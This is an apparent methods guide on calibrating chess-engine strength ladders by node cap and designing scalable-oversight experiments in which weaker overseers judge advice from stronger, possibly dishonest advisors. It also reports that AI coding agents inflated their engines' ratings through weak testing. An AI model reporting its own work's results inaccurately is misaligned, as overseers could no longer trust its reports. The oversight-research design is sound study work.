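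Leela (Lc0) has a very different curve. At one node per move, it evaluates the current position and plays the move its network rates highest, without searching any replies. Meloni still put it above 2200 at that setting, and around 3000 at 100 nodes. Its curve also bent after about 10,000 nodes, though Meloni's hardware limited the tests to 100,000. *Leela vs Stockfish* (Mike, 2019) had found a similar result with older versions. Leela at one node scored 48.5 points out of 53 against Stockfish 10 at 750 nodes, a gap of roughly 410 Elo.

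Meloni also ran Stockfish 13 with the older hand-written evaluation instead of its neural network. Below 700 or 800 nodes, the old evaluation matched the network and sometimes beat it. At very high node counts, the network version needed only a sixteenth as many nodes to reach the same rating. The effect of changing the evaluation therefore depends on the node cap, and an experimenter who uses several networks needs a separate ladder for each.

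The engine tester John Kominek reported a newer, very similar sweep with Stockfish 15 in the forum thread *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022), and found the same relationship between the two evaluations. In November 2025, Kominek published curves for five Stockfish versions in the thread *The future of computer chess*. In *nodes equivalence of chess engines*, Blass (2024) gave ratings for Stockfish 16.1 at five low node caps, from 1709 at 512 nodes to 2779 at 8,192, but warned that they were based on too few games to be accurate.

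These sources disagree too much for anyone to equate a node count with a human level of play. One reader of Meloni's page, rated about 1500, found 1,000 nodes about an even match. Blass rates Stockfish 16.1 at 2043 with 1,024 nodes. The versions and rating scales differ, and an experimenter who uses either figure could be off by several hundred points.

For studies that report a depth instead of a node count, Kominek compared the two kinds of limit. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10 was about even with the same engine at 8,192 nodes over 648 games (157 wins, 156 losses). At depth 12, it was about 34 points weaker than at 32,768 nodes.

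### Diminishing returns

Doubling the node count increases an engine's strength far more at low node counts than at high ones. The table shows the gain from each doubling for Houdini 3, from a 2013 experiment, and for Stockfish 16.1, calculated from Blass's ratings.

| Doubling (nodes per move) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 16.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 to 1,024 | | 333 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | | 253 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 267 |
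| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 217 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 | |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | |

The gains from extra thinking time shrank sooner for Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, than for Houdini 3. The 2021 experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's thinking time. Its gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around a million nodes per move, while Houdini 3 was still gaining 79 at four million. At the longest times tested, doubling from 45 to 90 seconds added only 14 points, which a match of 100 games can't distinguish from zero.

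Kominek's 2025 curves suggest that this is a general trend. The largest gain from any single doubling was about 100 points for Stockfish 1.31, 150 for Stockfish 5, 229 for Stockfish 11 and 319 for Stockfish 16. The Stockfish 16 gain occurred at very low node counts. Newer versions gain strength faster, so their curves flatten earlier. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, gave the impression, without measuring it, that doubling the speed of today's top engines adds almost nothing, compared with about 70 points in the past.

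An experimenter who wants a gap of 1,000 Elo points has to give the overseer a low node count. On Blass's figures, Stockfish 16.1 gains more than 1,000 points between 512 and 8,192 nodes, a factor of 16. Houdini 3 gained only 287 points between 512,000 and four million nodes, a factor of 8. Because equal steps in the logarithm of the node count are not equal steps in Elo, the shape of an oversight curve depends on which of the two is on the horizontal axis.

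### What draws and openings do to the gap

A curve can flatten because the engine has stopped improving or because the games no longer reveal the improvement. In the Stockfish developers' matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, the measured gap depended heavily on the openings. Each engine had 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish 17 measured as 72 points stronger from a set of ordinary three-move openings, and 164 points stronger from openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each figure comes from 71,680 games, so the difference isn't noise.

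The measured gap between two strong engines can be small even when one is clearly better, mainly because of draws. Strong engines that start from a level position usually draw, and a draw counts as half a point however much better one of them played. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is a convincing victory but a score of only 58.5%, or a gap of 60 Elo points. If only the 21 decisive games counted, the gap would be about 390 points.

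Draws also limit the rating gap a match can show. If a share d of the games ends in draws, the stronger player's average score can't exceed 1 − d/2, even by winning all the others, so the gap can't exceed 400 × log10((2 − d)/d). That limit is 191 rating points when half the games are drawn and 35 when nine in ten are. This is why ratings crowd together near the top of engine lists. Kominek estimated a draw rate of 94% between equal opponents in a group of leading engines on CCRL's list, and 97% when they ran on four processors.

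Kominek attributes the ceiling to the length of a chess game. Once two engines make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, most games end before either has made one. If games lasted a million moves, there could be further classes of player above today's best. The ceiling also depends on the openings. Kominek saw a limit near 4000 with a set of 324 shuffled starting positions, and thought 4500 reasonable for openings that favour one side.

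The Stockfish developers use a measure that is less sensitive to openings. Test matches normally use each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours, so the unit is a pair of games in which an engine can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2. Writing n with the score for the number of such pairs,

normalized game pair Elo = 100 × log10((2 × n₂ + n₁.₅) / (2 × n₀ + n₀.₅)).

The formula leaves out pairs that finished 1–1. With ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 scored 2 points in 1,196 pairs, 1½ in 12,279, ½ in 131 and 0 in none. The other 22,234 pairs, 62% of the total, finished 1–1. The ratio is 14,671 to 131, or 112, which gives 205. With the one-sided openings, only 15% of pairs finished 1–1, and the ratio was 31,692 to 196, or 162, which gives 221. Ordinary Elo was more than twice as high with the one-sided openings, while this measure was 16 points higher.

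The measure depends somewhat on the openings. At the shorter time control, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, the two sets of openings gave 155 and 185. A score of 100 means a tenfold ratio of won pairs to lost pairs, with 2–0 pairs counting double, so the units are unrelated to ordinary Elo points.

| Stockfish 17 over Stockfish 14 | 10 s + 0.1 s | 60 s + 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, ordinary openings | 108 | 72 |
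| Elo, one-sided openings | 165 | 164 |
| Normalized game pair Elo, ordinary openings | 155 | 205 |
| Normalized game pair Elo, one-sided openings | 185 | 221 |
| Time odds | about 6 | about 16 |

The first and third rows show that, with ordinary openings, giving both engines six times as long to think cut the Elo gap by a third but raised the pair measure by a third. Whether the gap widens as both engines think longer therefore depends on which measure is used.

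The term "game pair Elo" is also ambiguous unless a report says how the figure was calculated. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a 500-game match between a new Stockfish build and Stockfish 15, with a standard Elo gap of 131 and a "gamepair Elo" of 307. The 307 comes from applying the ordinary formula with each pair counted as a single game. The Stockfish developers' formula gives 157 for the same results.

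### Time odds

Time odds express the gap as a ratio of thinking times. The experimenter gives the weaker engine more time until the two engines score equally. Every version of Elo gives a difference of zero for equal scores, so the result doesn't depend on which version the experimenter uses.

At the short time control, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match Stockfish 17. Given six times as long, it trailed by 7 points with one set of openings and led by 5 with the other. When the Stockfish developers released version 17, they therefore told users of version 14 that they could analyse at least six times faster at roughly the same quality by upgrading. At the longer time control, Stockfish 14 still trailed when given eight times as long, by 46 points with one set of openings and 7 with the other. The developers' raw results stop at eight times, so the factor of 16 is an extrapolation.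 It is plausible because the pair measure fell from about 100 at four times the time to about 50 at eight, and another such drop would bring it to zero.

The factor can be much larger for engines further apart in strength. In a forum thread Blass started on matches between old and new versions at very unequal node counts, Kominek used curves to project an even match between Stockfish 17.1 with 10,000 nodes per move and Stockfish 1.9.1 with 10 million, a factor of 1,000. The factor also grows as the stronger engine gets more nodes. Blass estimated that when Stockfish 16.1's nodes doubled from 1,024 to 2,048, an old engine called Movei needed about 1.35 million nodes instead of 135,000 to keep up. A time-odds figure for two engines is therefore incomplete unless it states how much time the stronger engine had.

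Time odds add no information when the players are copies of the same engine at different caps. If the experimenter caps the overseer at 1,000 nodes and the advisor at 64,000, the time odds are just the ratio of the caps, 64. The measure is useful when the players differ in version or network, because it expresses the gap in the same unit as the computing budget. It also helps show whether an overseer could close the gap just by taking longer. An engine with a poor enough network might never catch up, however much its budget is multiplied, and the time odds are then undefined.

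Ordinary Elo is still the right measure for predicting the score of a match played under the same conditions as the games used to calculate it. The pair measure is better for comparing gaps between strong engines across studies that used different openings.

### Pools, self-play and people

An engine's rating also depends on which opponents it played. Kominek refitted CCRL's results for the opponents that Stockfish 15 and Komodo Dragon 3.1 had in common. Stockfish came out 3.7 points ahead in the joint fit but 31 ahead in the games between the two. On four processors, it was 9 points ahead in the joint fit and 22 ahead in direct games. Kominek attributes this to Komodo being better at beating weak opponents and Stockfish being better against its equals. The 31-point lead comes from only 56 games (5 wins, 51 draws) and has an error of about ±26, so it is weak evidence about those two engines.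 But the mechanism Kominek describes is a good reason to play the overseer against the advisor directly unless the score would be extremely one-sided.

Ladders of node limits consist mostly of self-play matches, and engine testers commonly believe that self-play exaggerates gains. This is plausibly because the copy with more nodes searches nearly everything the other copy does and more, so it exploits the weaker copy's mistakes very reliably. An unrelated engine has different strengths and may exploit weaknesses that both copies share. If self-play does exaggerate gains, Meloni's figures at the low end may be too low, because a chain of self-play matches connects them to Fruit's rating of 2830.

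When the overseer and advisor are two copies of one engine, the self-play gap is the correct one to use. It becomes a problem when someone compares it with the gap between a person and an engine, or between two different engines.

Engine ratings are also hard to read as human ratings, because the link to human play is old and poorly documented. Kominek recalled that SSDF calibrated its list mostly from games between dedicated chess computers and Swedish club players rated 1500 to 2200, but could not find the notes. Ratings above that range are extrapolated from games between engines. The human scale has also changed. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), results between people in 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 did not follow FIDE's table of expected scores. To bring the two into line, FIDE raised only the ratings below 2000 on 1 March 2024.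 A rating of 1500 therefore represents a different level of play before and after that date, and an engine list anchored twenty years ago doesn't reflect the change.

### How many games a rating needs

The error in a measured gap comes from how much single results vary. For two equal players who draw a share d of their games, the variance of one result is (1 − d)/4, because a win or a loss is half a point from the average and a draw is on it. Over N games, the standard error of the score is the square root of (1 − d)/(4N). Near a score of 50%, each percentage point equals about 6.95 Elo points.

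If half of 1,000 games are drawn, the variance per game is 0.125 and the standard error is √(0.125/1000) = 0.0112, or 1.12 percentage points. That equals 7.8 Elo points, which gives a 95% range of about ±15 (1.96 × 7.8). *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* (2024) lists margins that match this calculation. With about half the games drawn, they are ±15 for a network after 1,000 games and ±3 for Stockfish after 25,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so ±5 would take about 9,300 games.

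A short match can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between two engines. In the *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a tournament report from August 2026, Stockfish 13 played 40 games against each of two builds of the engine Berserk 11.1. It scored 76% against one and 64% against the other, which correspond to gaps of 200 and 100 Elo points, though the two builds should be equally strong.

The calculation above treats games as independent, but the two games of a pair are not. Michel reported in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* that they are quite strongly correlated. With one-sided openings, this correlation usually reduces the error, because whoever has the good side tends to win and the opening's influence cancels within the pair. For NextChessMove's match of 500 games, treating the games as independent gives an error of ±22, while using the 250 pair scores gives ±13, which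 matches the published figure. The same precision would have taken about three times as many independent games.

Two node-limited engines will play exactly the same game every time they start from the same opening with the same colours, if each uses one thread and begins every game with an empty hash table. Each opening therefore gives only two useful games, one for each assignment of colours, so 1,000 useful games need 500 different openings. Further repeats add to the game count without adding evidence. Opening files are also worth checking for duplicates, since Kominek found ten in a set of gambit openings that was supposed to contain a hundred.

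### What happened when coding agents rated their own engines

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) gives a sense of how wrong an uncalibrated rating can be. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had built 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, and had usually estimated each engine's rating by playing it against Stockfish. Acher and Jézéquel re-rated the engines on one scale by having every engine that could play under tournament conditions play the same five opponents, at 120 seconds plus one second per move. Two opponents were independent engines with CCRL ratings of 1820 and 2150. The other three were Stockfish 18 at different skill levels, which the researchers had first calibrated against those two.

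Most of the agents' ratings were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The largest overestimate was for an engine written in assembly language, which its agent rated at 2481 but which scored 1403 ± 196 on the common scale, a difference of 1,078 points. Three engines were stronger than their agents had estimated, by 110, 202 and 426 points. The common scale also has large errors, since the calibrated skill levels were uncertain by more than 100 points, so a 200-point discrepancy for any one engine may not be real. But these errors are too small to explain the overall pattern of overestimation.

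When the researchers reran the original tests for 11 of the engines, nine gave a rating within 150 points of the agent's estimate, so the agents had not made the numbers up. For the seven engines where a direct comparison was possible, the reruns still averaged 348 points above the engines' ratings on the common scale, so the method was at fault. Acher and Jézéquel identify three causes. The agents typically played 10 to 30 games per opponent, often allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, and relied on the labels on Stockfish's UCI_Elo setting, which weakens the engine's choice of moves to aim for a target rating. On the researchers' laptop, the setting labelled 2400 played at about 2050 and the one labelled 2600 at about 2150.

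One engine scored 35% against the 2000 setting and 70% against the 2200 setting, which should be stronger. Acher and Jézéquel take this as proof that a higher label doesn't always mean a stronger opponent, and that more games would not help. With only 20 games at each setting, chance could explain much of the difference. The compression at the top is better evidence because it came from a separate calibration.

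The study's ratings were also unreliable for players far from any anchor. The first fit gave one Stockfish setting a rating of 5952, because its only opponent had lost every game. New matches against opponents closer in strength brought the rating down to 2262 ± 189. Two engines that lost all their games got ratings below −3000. An engine written in APL was rated 686 when the fit included all the anchors, and 1373 when it used only games among the 34 engines and tied the scale to one of the strongest. An experimenter who needs very weak overseers should therefore also have an anchor at the weak end, even if it is only a program that plays random legal moves.

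### A calibration procedure

The following procedure would give a usable scale for an oversight experiment with node-limited engines.

1. Fix the build, the network file, the hash size and the number of threads (one), and use the same values in the oversight experiment itself.
2. Play short pilot matches at caps that double each time, then choose the final spacing. Acher and Jézéquel looked for opponents against whom the expected score was between 30% and 70%, which means gaps of up to about 150 points. Near 1,000 nodes, a doubling for a recent Stockfish is worth 250 to 330 points, so each cap there should be about 1.4 times the last.
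3. Collect at least 500 different openings and play each one twice, with colours reversed. Repeat a few of the matches with a second set of openings to see how far the gaps move.
4. Play 1,000 games between each pair of neighbouring caps, and decide on that number beforehand. Stopping when one side is clearly ahead is fine for deciding which engine is stronger, but tends to exaggerate by how much.
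5. Play some matches that skip a rung. If A leads B by 150 points and B leads C by 150, A should lead C by about 300. A large discrepancy means that the single scale doesn't describe these players well.
6. Add two or three unrelated engines with published ratings, spread along the ladder. To adjust the clock for a CCRL rating, use the project's own speed test, which according to Banks is the Stockfish 10 benchmark.
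7. Fit all the ratings together. To get the errors, draw opening pairs at random from the results, with replacement, and refit a few hundred times.

Errors accumulate along the ladder. If each step has an independent error of ±15, a gap that spans ten steps has an error of about ±48. Adding games at the low caps takes little time. One core searching a million nodes a second plays 1,000 games at 1,000 nodes per move in about three minutes, but it needs nearly two days for the same match at a million nodes per move. The experimenter should therefore put most of the machine time into the high caps, or use a weaker advisor.

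A human overseer also has to play against the ladder, starting near the rung where the score is about even. Few participants will play more than thirty games, and thirty games with one in ten drawn would measure a person's level only to within about 120 points. Differences of 50 points between human overseers are therefore too small to plot.

The experimenter should publish the node caps and the number of pairs at each score from 0 to 2 alongside the results. Readers can then calculate whichever measure of the gap they want, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

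## Designing an experiment that plots oversight success against the gap

Calibrated engine settings provide the horizontal axis of an oversight curve. For the vertical axis, the experimenter must choose an overseer, a set of advisors, a task, a measure of success and controls.

### A proposal with two unlabelled engines

One plan grew out of the Deception Chess games, in which a player took advice from several people, some of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. A forum user suggested starting with a simpler experiment, without deception or spoken explanations. The aim was to find out when a player can identify the better of two engines more efficiently than by playing them against each other, and how much seeing the engines' analysis helps. The plan has four steps.

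1. The player finds an engine of about their own strength and consults it during games against other engines. After enough games, the player and engine together have a baseline rating.
2. The player does the same with a series of stronger engines, each ideally no more than about 300 rating points above the last.
3. The player consults two engines at once without knowing which is which. In version A the player sees only each engine's top moves and their scores. In version B the player can also look at the lines of play each engine expects, up to some depth. In version C the player can use the engines in any way, including playing them against each other while the player's own clock runs.
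4. The player repeats step 3 with other randomly chosen pairs.

The proposer expected the rating with two engines to fall between the rating with the worse one alone and the rating with the better one alone. A player who can tell the engines apart should come close to the higher rating. The result for a player who is guessing depends on the game. If one blunder usually decides it, taking half the moves from the worse engine is nearly as bad as taking all of them, so the rating should be near the lower one. If every move contributes a little, the rating should be near the midpoint. The proposer thought chess was closer to the first case.

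Versions B and C should be easier for the player than A. The worse engine should do relatively more damage when the two engines are close in strength, and when both are far above the player. The proposer mainly wanted to know how these two effects trade off, for example whether it is easier to tell an 1800 engine from a 2100 or a 2700 from a 3300. The second pair is twice as far apart, but both engines are stronger than nearly every human player. There might also be a ceiling above which the player is always guessing. The player might side with the worse engine because that engine agrees with them more often. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in language-model judges.

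The proposer noted that the player might recognise an engine from its timing or openings. A script should also hide the depth and node counts that engines report, because they would immediately reveal which engine is stronger.

The main problem is the number of games required, since even a rating accurate to within about 120 points takes thirty. Four pairs of engines in three versions need twelve ratings, or 360 games, and with engines 300 points apart the whole effect would be at most about 300 points. The proposer suggested an automated version, in which a script uses a fairly weak engine to choose between the recommendations. That makes it practical to run thousands of games, though weak engines make mistakes that people wouldn't. The proposer was not keen to run the experiment and doubted that any result would change anyone's mind about the larger questions of AI risk. The design is still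 a good template because it measures how well a player can use honest advice, which any later experiment with dishonest advisors needs as a baseline.

### Choosing the overseer and the advisors

The overseer should fail in the way the experimenter wants to study, so the choice between a node-limited engine and a network such as Maia depends on the kind of failure being studied. A person is the most realistic overseer but can supply far fewer judgements.

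An engine also needs a rule for judging advice. The simplest rule uses the UCI option "searchmoves", which limits the search to the moves on a list. The script lists the engine's own move and the advisor's move, and the engine returns whichever it scores higher.

At least one advisor should be about as strong as the overseer. Its advice should help only a little, so a large benefit would suggest a fault in the set-up. This advisor can't be a copy of the overseer with the same node cap, because the copy would always propose the move the overseer would have chosen anyway.

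With two advisors, the experimenter also has to decide whether the overseer is weaker than both. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) separates a milder assumption, that the overseer is weaker than the better advisor only, from a stronger one, that it is weaker than both. An overseer rated 1800 with advisors rated 1500 and 2100 fits the milder assumption, and can do well by recognising the weaker advisor's bad advice. It can't do this with advisors rated 2100 and 2400, since both are stronger than it is. The same paper ties capability to the accuracy of each party's unaided answers. An oversight experiment can record this easily by having the overseer and each advisor answer every test position alone. The difference in accuracy gives a second measure of the gap, taken on the task itself.

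A second measure is useful because ratings sometimes fail to form a single scale. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports games between three strength-limited Stockfish settings at 10 milliseconds per move. The setting labelled 2500 scored 93.8% against the one labelled 2000, and the 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest. But the 2500 setting scored 93.9% against the lowest, so it measured as about 470 points stronger than each of the other two. The settings ranked in the right order, but no single set of ratings fits all three results.

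### Why one sweep is not enough

An experimenter can widen the gap by strengthening the advisor or by weakening the overseer. There is good evidence from language models that these two changes can affect oversight differently even when the resulting gap is the same size.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For many pairs of model sizes from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, they measured how much of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct answers this method recovered. On 22 language tasks, the share recovered fell when the gap widened because the supervisor was weaker, but rose when it widened because the student was larger.

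On chess puzzles, where the models had to give the solution's first move, the share recovered fell as the gap widened, whether the supervisor was made smaller or the student larger. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. The larger model in these experiments was a student, not an advisor, so the results may not carry over to advice. But an experimenter who varied only the student on the language tasks would have concluded that larger gaps make supervision easier.

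The remedy is a grid that pairs every overseer with every advisor. With overseers rated 1500, 2000 and 2500 and advisors rated 2000, 2500 and 3000, a gap of 500 points occurs three times. If oversight success is about equal in those three cells, the gap may be a sufficient description. A simple model tests this on the whole grid:

log-odds of a correct judgement = a + b × (overseer's rating) − c × (advisor's rating).

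If b and c are equal, only the difference between the ratings matters. If b is larger, a point of overseer strength has a larger effect than a point of advisor strength, and plotting success against the gap alone will be misleading. The same approach answers the forum proposer's question about two advisors, but the model then needs one term for the difference between the advisors' ratings and one for how far their average rating is above the player's.

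### Choosing the task

A whole game comes closest to real supervision, because mistakes accumulate and the overseer can decide when to be suspicious. But each game takes a long time and produces only one result, which most of the moves don't affect. The overseer can also learn from how earlier advice turned out, but a dishonest advisor can give good advice for most of the game and lie on only a few moves.

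A reader of the Deception Chess games argued for testing single moves instead, in positions where strong players agree on the answer and weak players are unsure. This would be faster and give less noisy results per minute. It would also stop the overseer from using hindsight to identify the honest advisor, which the reader thought made the test more representative. But the same reader expected hindsight to be very useful in practice, so a single-move test leaves out something real overseers will have. The reader also warned that debaters with plenty of time can more or less play out the game and show who is right. An experiment should therefore limit the length of the lines an advisor can show.

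Another forum user pointed out that a purely tactical move is too easy to verify, and recommended positions where one move is better for strategic reasons. The forum post *AI debate* offers readers a test of this general kind. One of its two positions comes with a written debate between two imaginary AIs, so every reader judges the same arguments. The test is meant for players rated below about 1900 on Lichess, 1700 on Chess.com or 1500 by FIDE, the international chess federation.

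Brendan Long's *A chess training app for imitation learning* describes a working system for choices between two moves. The app takes positions from Lichess games, excluding some fast game types and positions where the game was already decided or the move made little difference. It shows the move the player made and the move Stockfish prefers, and the user picks one. The app aims to show pairs that the user will get right 80% of the time. Beginners see pairs with a large difference in winning chances that a shallow search can detect. Better users see smaller differences, or ones that need a deeper search. The median difference is 44 percentage points for users in the app's lowest rating band (0 to 400), 32 for 1200 to 1600, and 7 for 2400 to 2800. The app's ratings are not real chess ratings, but an experimenter could grade test positions in the same way.

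Readers of Long's post objected that choosing between two moves differs from playing chess, because the hard part is often thinking of the right move at all. Long agreed. This is less of a problem in an oversight experiment, since a real advisor also supplies the candidate move, but the overseer's success at choosing still can't be used to measure how well it plays.

The most useful task for plotting the curve is probably the one Miller and colleagues suggested, in which the overseer commits to a move and then accepts or rejects the advisor's. The overseer's own move is then either a mistake it was inclined to make or a good move it might be talked out of. Positions where the two moves match don't test the overseer's judgement, so the experimenter should count them separately.

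### Keeping the positions fixed

If the overseer and advisor play out games, changing the advisor also changes the positions they reach. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) measured a related effect in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*. They represented each position as a network that links pieces to the pieces they attack or defend, and to contested empty squares. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which is higher when more of the pieces are linked to each other.

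In one experiment, Stockfish limited to depth 1 played Stockfish at depths 5, 10 and 20, starting from grandmaster openings. Against depth 5, the tension still rose to a moderate peak in the middle of the game, but it was much lower against depths 10 and 20. The games also got shorter, and few lasted beyond 85 half-moves. Cerioli and colleagues explain that the stronger player quickly takes control and simplifies the position. They did not measure the gaps in Elo, and they call existing conversions from depth to Elo coarse.

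An overseer judging moves from those games would have faced simpler and more lopsided positions as the gap grew. Its accuracy might have risen because the positions were easy, or become meaningless because every available move lost. In the forum proposal the opponent is a third engine, so the effect may be weaker, but a stronger advisor would still lead the player into different positions.

The experimenter can avoid this by using the same list of positions for every overseer and advisor. The positions should come from games that none of them played, with at most one from each game. The experimenter should use a reference engine to remove positions where the game is already decided, and settle the list before looking at any judgements.

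The players used to choose positions should be different from those used in the test. If the experimenter keeps the positions that a noisy overseer got wrong in a pilot, the overseer will do better on them the second time even without help. Flick and colleagues ran into a similar problem with openings. They chose the best-scoring of four replies for Black in 6,960 games, then tested the chosen replies in new games. The replies showed no detectable advantage there, scoring 3 to 4 percentage points below letting Stockfish choose freely, a difference small enough to be chance.

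For the same reason, a measure of a position's difficulty should not depend on how well the overseer did. Flick and colleagues propose a measure for openings that uses only a strong engine's scores. It includes the number of moves within half a pawn of the best one, the share of positions with only one such move, and how much worse the second-best move is, capped at three pawns. An oversight experiment could record the first and last of these for each position and check whether the curve has the same shape for easy and hard positions.

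### Accuracy and its baselines

The most direct outcome is judgement accuracy, the share of cases in which the overseer ends up with the move that the reference engine prefers. Three simple policies provide baselines:

- *no advice*: the overseer always keeps its own move;
- *blind trust*: it always takes the advisor's move;
- *random choice*: it tosses a coin between them.

Suppose the advisor has the better move in 90% of disagreements. An overseer that always trusts the advisor then scores 90%, one that chooses at random scores 50%, and one that gets no advice scores 10%. An overseer that judges each case and scores 85% would have done better by always trusting the advisor. As the advisor gets stronger, the score for blind trust approaches 100%, so plain accuracy can rise with the gap even if the overseer's judgement gets steadily worse.

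To measure that judgement, the experimenter has to score the overseer's responses to good and bad advice separately. If the overseer accepts 80% of good advice and rejects 40% of bad advice, the average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 60%. An overseer who accepts all advice scores 50%, because they accept all the good advice but reject none of the bad. Rejecting all advice or tossing a coin also scores 50%. Any result reliably above 50% means that the overseer can tell good advice from bad to some extent. Plain accuracy is worth plotting too, because it shows whether the overseer's judgement was useful in practice.

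Even with a fixed list of positions, the positions where the advisor is wrong depend on its strength. A very strong advisor errs mostly in difficult positions, so its bad advice is rarer and harder to recognise. This is arguably part of what a larger gap means. An experimenter who wants to remove this effect can fix one good and one bad move for each position and randomly assign the advisor to support one of them. All advisors then get the same cases and differ only in the lines they offer as support. But half the time the advisor is supporting a move it may evaluate as bad, so the experiment now measures resistance to deception.

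The no-advice baseline should get as much search or thinking time as the assisted overseer. If an engine searches 1,000 nodes to find its own move and another 1,000 to check the advisor's, the doubled search adds about 250 Elo points at this level. The unaided engine should therefore get 2,000 nodes too. Human overseers should get the same number of minutes with and without advice.

The experiment should also include some cases with an obvious answer, such as advice that gives away the queen for nothing. If the overseer accepts these, something is wrong with the procedure. Flick and colleagues used Connect Four for this kind of check, because theory shows that the first player can force a win only by opening in the centre column. Their analysis found a 22.5-point advantage for that column. They point out that this only shows the method can detect large effects.

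In their later studies they also divided the games for each condition into 29 blocks, played the blocks in random order, and calculated their errors from the differences between blocks. Doing the same would protect an oversight experiment against changes during a long run, such as a participant getting tired.

### Performance gap recovered

The measure that Burns and colleagues used is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

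PGR = (result with supervision − overseer's own result) / (advisor's result − overseer's own result).

A PGR of 0 means the combination does no better than the overseer alone, and 1 means it matches the advisor. In the original experiments, the formula used the larger model trained on correct answers in place of the advisor.

PGR is convenient because it puts different tasks on a common scale. But in an experiment with advice, blind trust always scores 1, so a high PGR can come from simple deference as well as careful oversight. Only a value clearly above 1 shows that the overseer caught more of the advisor's mistakes than it added of its own.

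PGR is also unstable when the gap is small, because the formula divides by the gap. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) includes a mathematics model whose weak supervisor had an accuracy of 11.4% and whose ceiling was 19.6%. The gap was only 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changed PGR by about 12 points. The methods compared had accuracies from 12.0% to 21.8%, which gave PGRs from 7% to 127%.

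In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model in one pair scored 0.894 on a test of common sense while the strong model's ceiling was 0.891, so the denominator of PGR was −0.003. A supervised model that scored 0.900, better than either, would have a PGR of −2. The researchers treat PGR as invalid in such cases and left those entries blank.

Noise grows in the same way. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, which became a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 because the gap was about 0.21. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because the two ends of the gap are also estimates. If each accuracy has a standard error e and the PGR is around one half, the standard error of the PGR is about 1.22 × e / gap. If each accuracy is near 60% and measured on 500 independent positions, e is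 2.2 percentage points. A PGR of 0.5 then has a standard error of 0.09 when the gap is 30 points and 0.54 when it is 5 points, which makes the second measurement useless. Using the same positions for all three measurements reduces the error somewhat, since hard positions lower all three together.

PGR is least reliable at the left end of an oversight curve, because the gap is smallest there. The experimenter should plot the three accuracies themselves and add PGR only where the gap is many times its standard error.

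### How many judgements each point needs

To find out whether an overseer does better than chance, the experimenter needs enough judgements to tell its true accuracy, p, from 50%. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), the number is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 judgements. Detecting an accuracy of 55% takes about 780 judgements, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

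Comparing two points on the curve takes more data than comparing one point with chance. Telling 60% at one gap from 50% at another takes about 390 judgements at each gap, if the judgements come from different positions. Testing whether a whole pattern changes takes even more. With 290 games in each of 30 cells, Flick and colleagues estimated that their overall test had only a 39% chance of detecting a 12-point departure by a single opening at one strength. For a planned follow-up, they calculated that detecting an 8-point change of this kind would take about 1,215 games per cell. An experimenter with a limited budget should therefore use a small grid with many judgements in each cell.

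These figures assume independent judgements. Suppose ten people each judge 20 positions, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 69. Adding people helps more than asking each person for more judgements.

For human overseers, 194 judgements at two minutes each take about six and a half hours, so five advisor settings need about 32 hours of participants' time before allowing for correlation. Every participant should judge some positions with each advisor, in random order and without learning the answers until the end. Otherwise, practice or differences between people could look like an effect of the gap. No participant should see the same position twice, but across the group each position should appear with every advisor.

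### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but the calculation would be the same for real ones.

The overseer is Stockfish with a cap of 1,000 nodes. The advisors are five copies with caps from about 2,000 to 60,000 nodes, and calibration matches put them 250, 500, 750, 1,000 and 1,250 Elo points above the overseer. The overseer and every advisor choose a move in each of 12,500 fixed positions. Where the overseer and an advisor differ, a reference engine searching ten million nodes decides which move is better, and the script drops cases where the two moves are nearly equal.

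The strongest advisor determines how many positions the experimenter needs. Suppose that this advisor and the overseer choose different moves in 40% of positions, that the experimenter discards half of those as near-ties, and that the overseer's move is better in 8% of the rest. Then 12,500 positions yield 12,500 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 200 cases of bad advice. The reference engine has to search the 5,000 positions where the moves differ for this advisor, which takes about 14 hours on one core at a million nodes a second.

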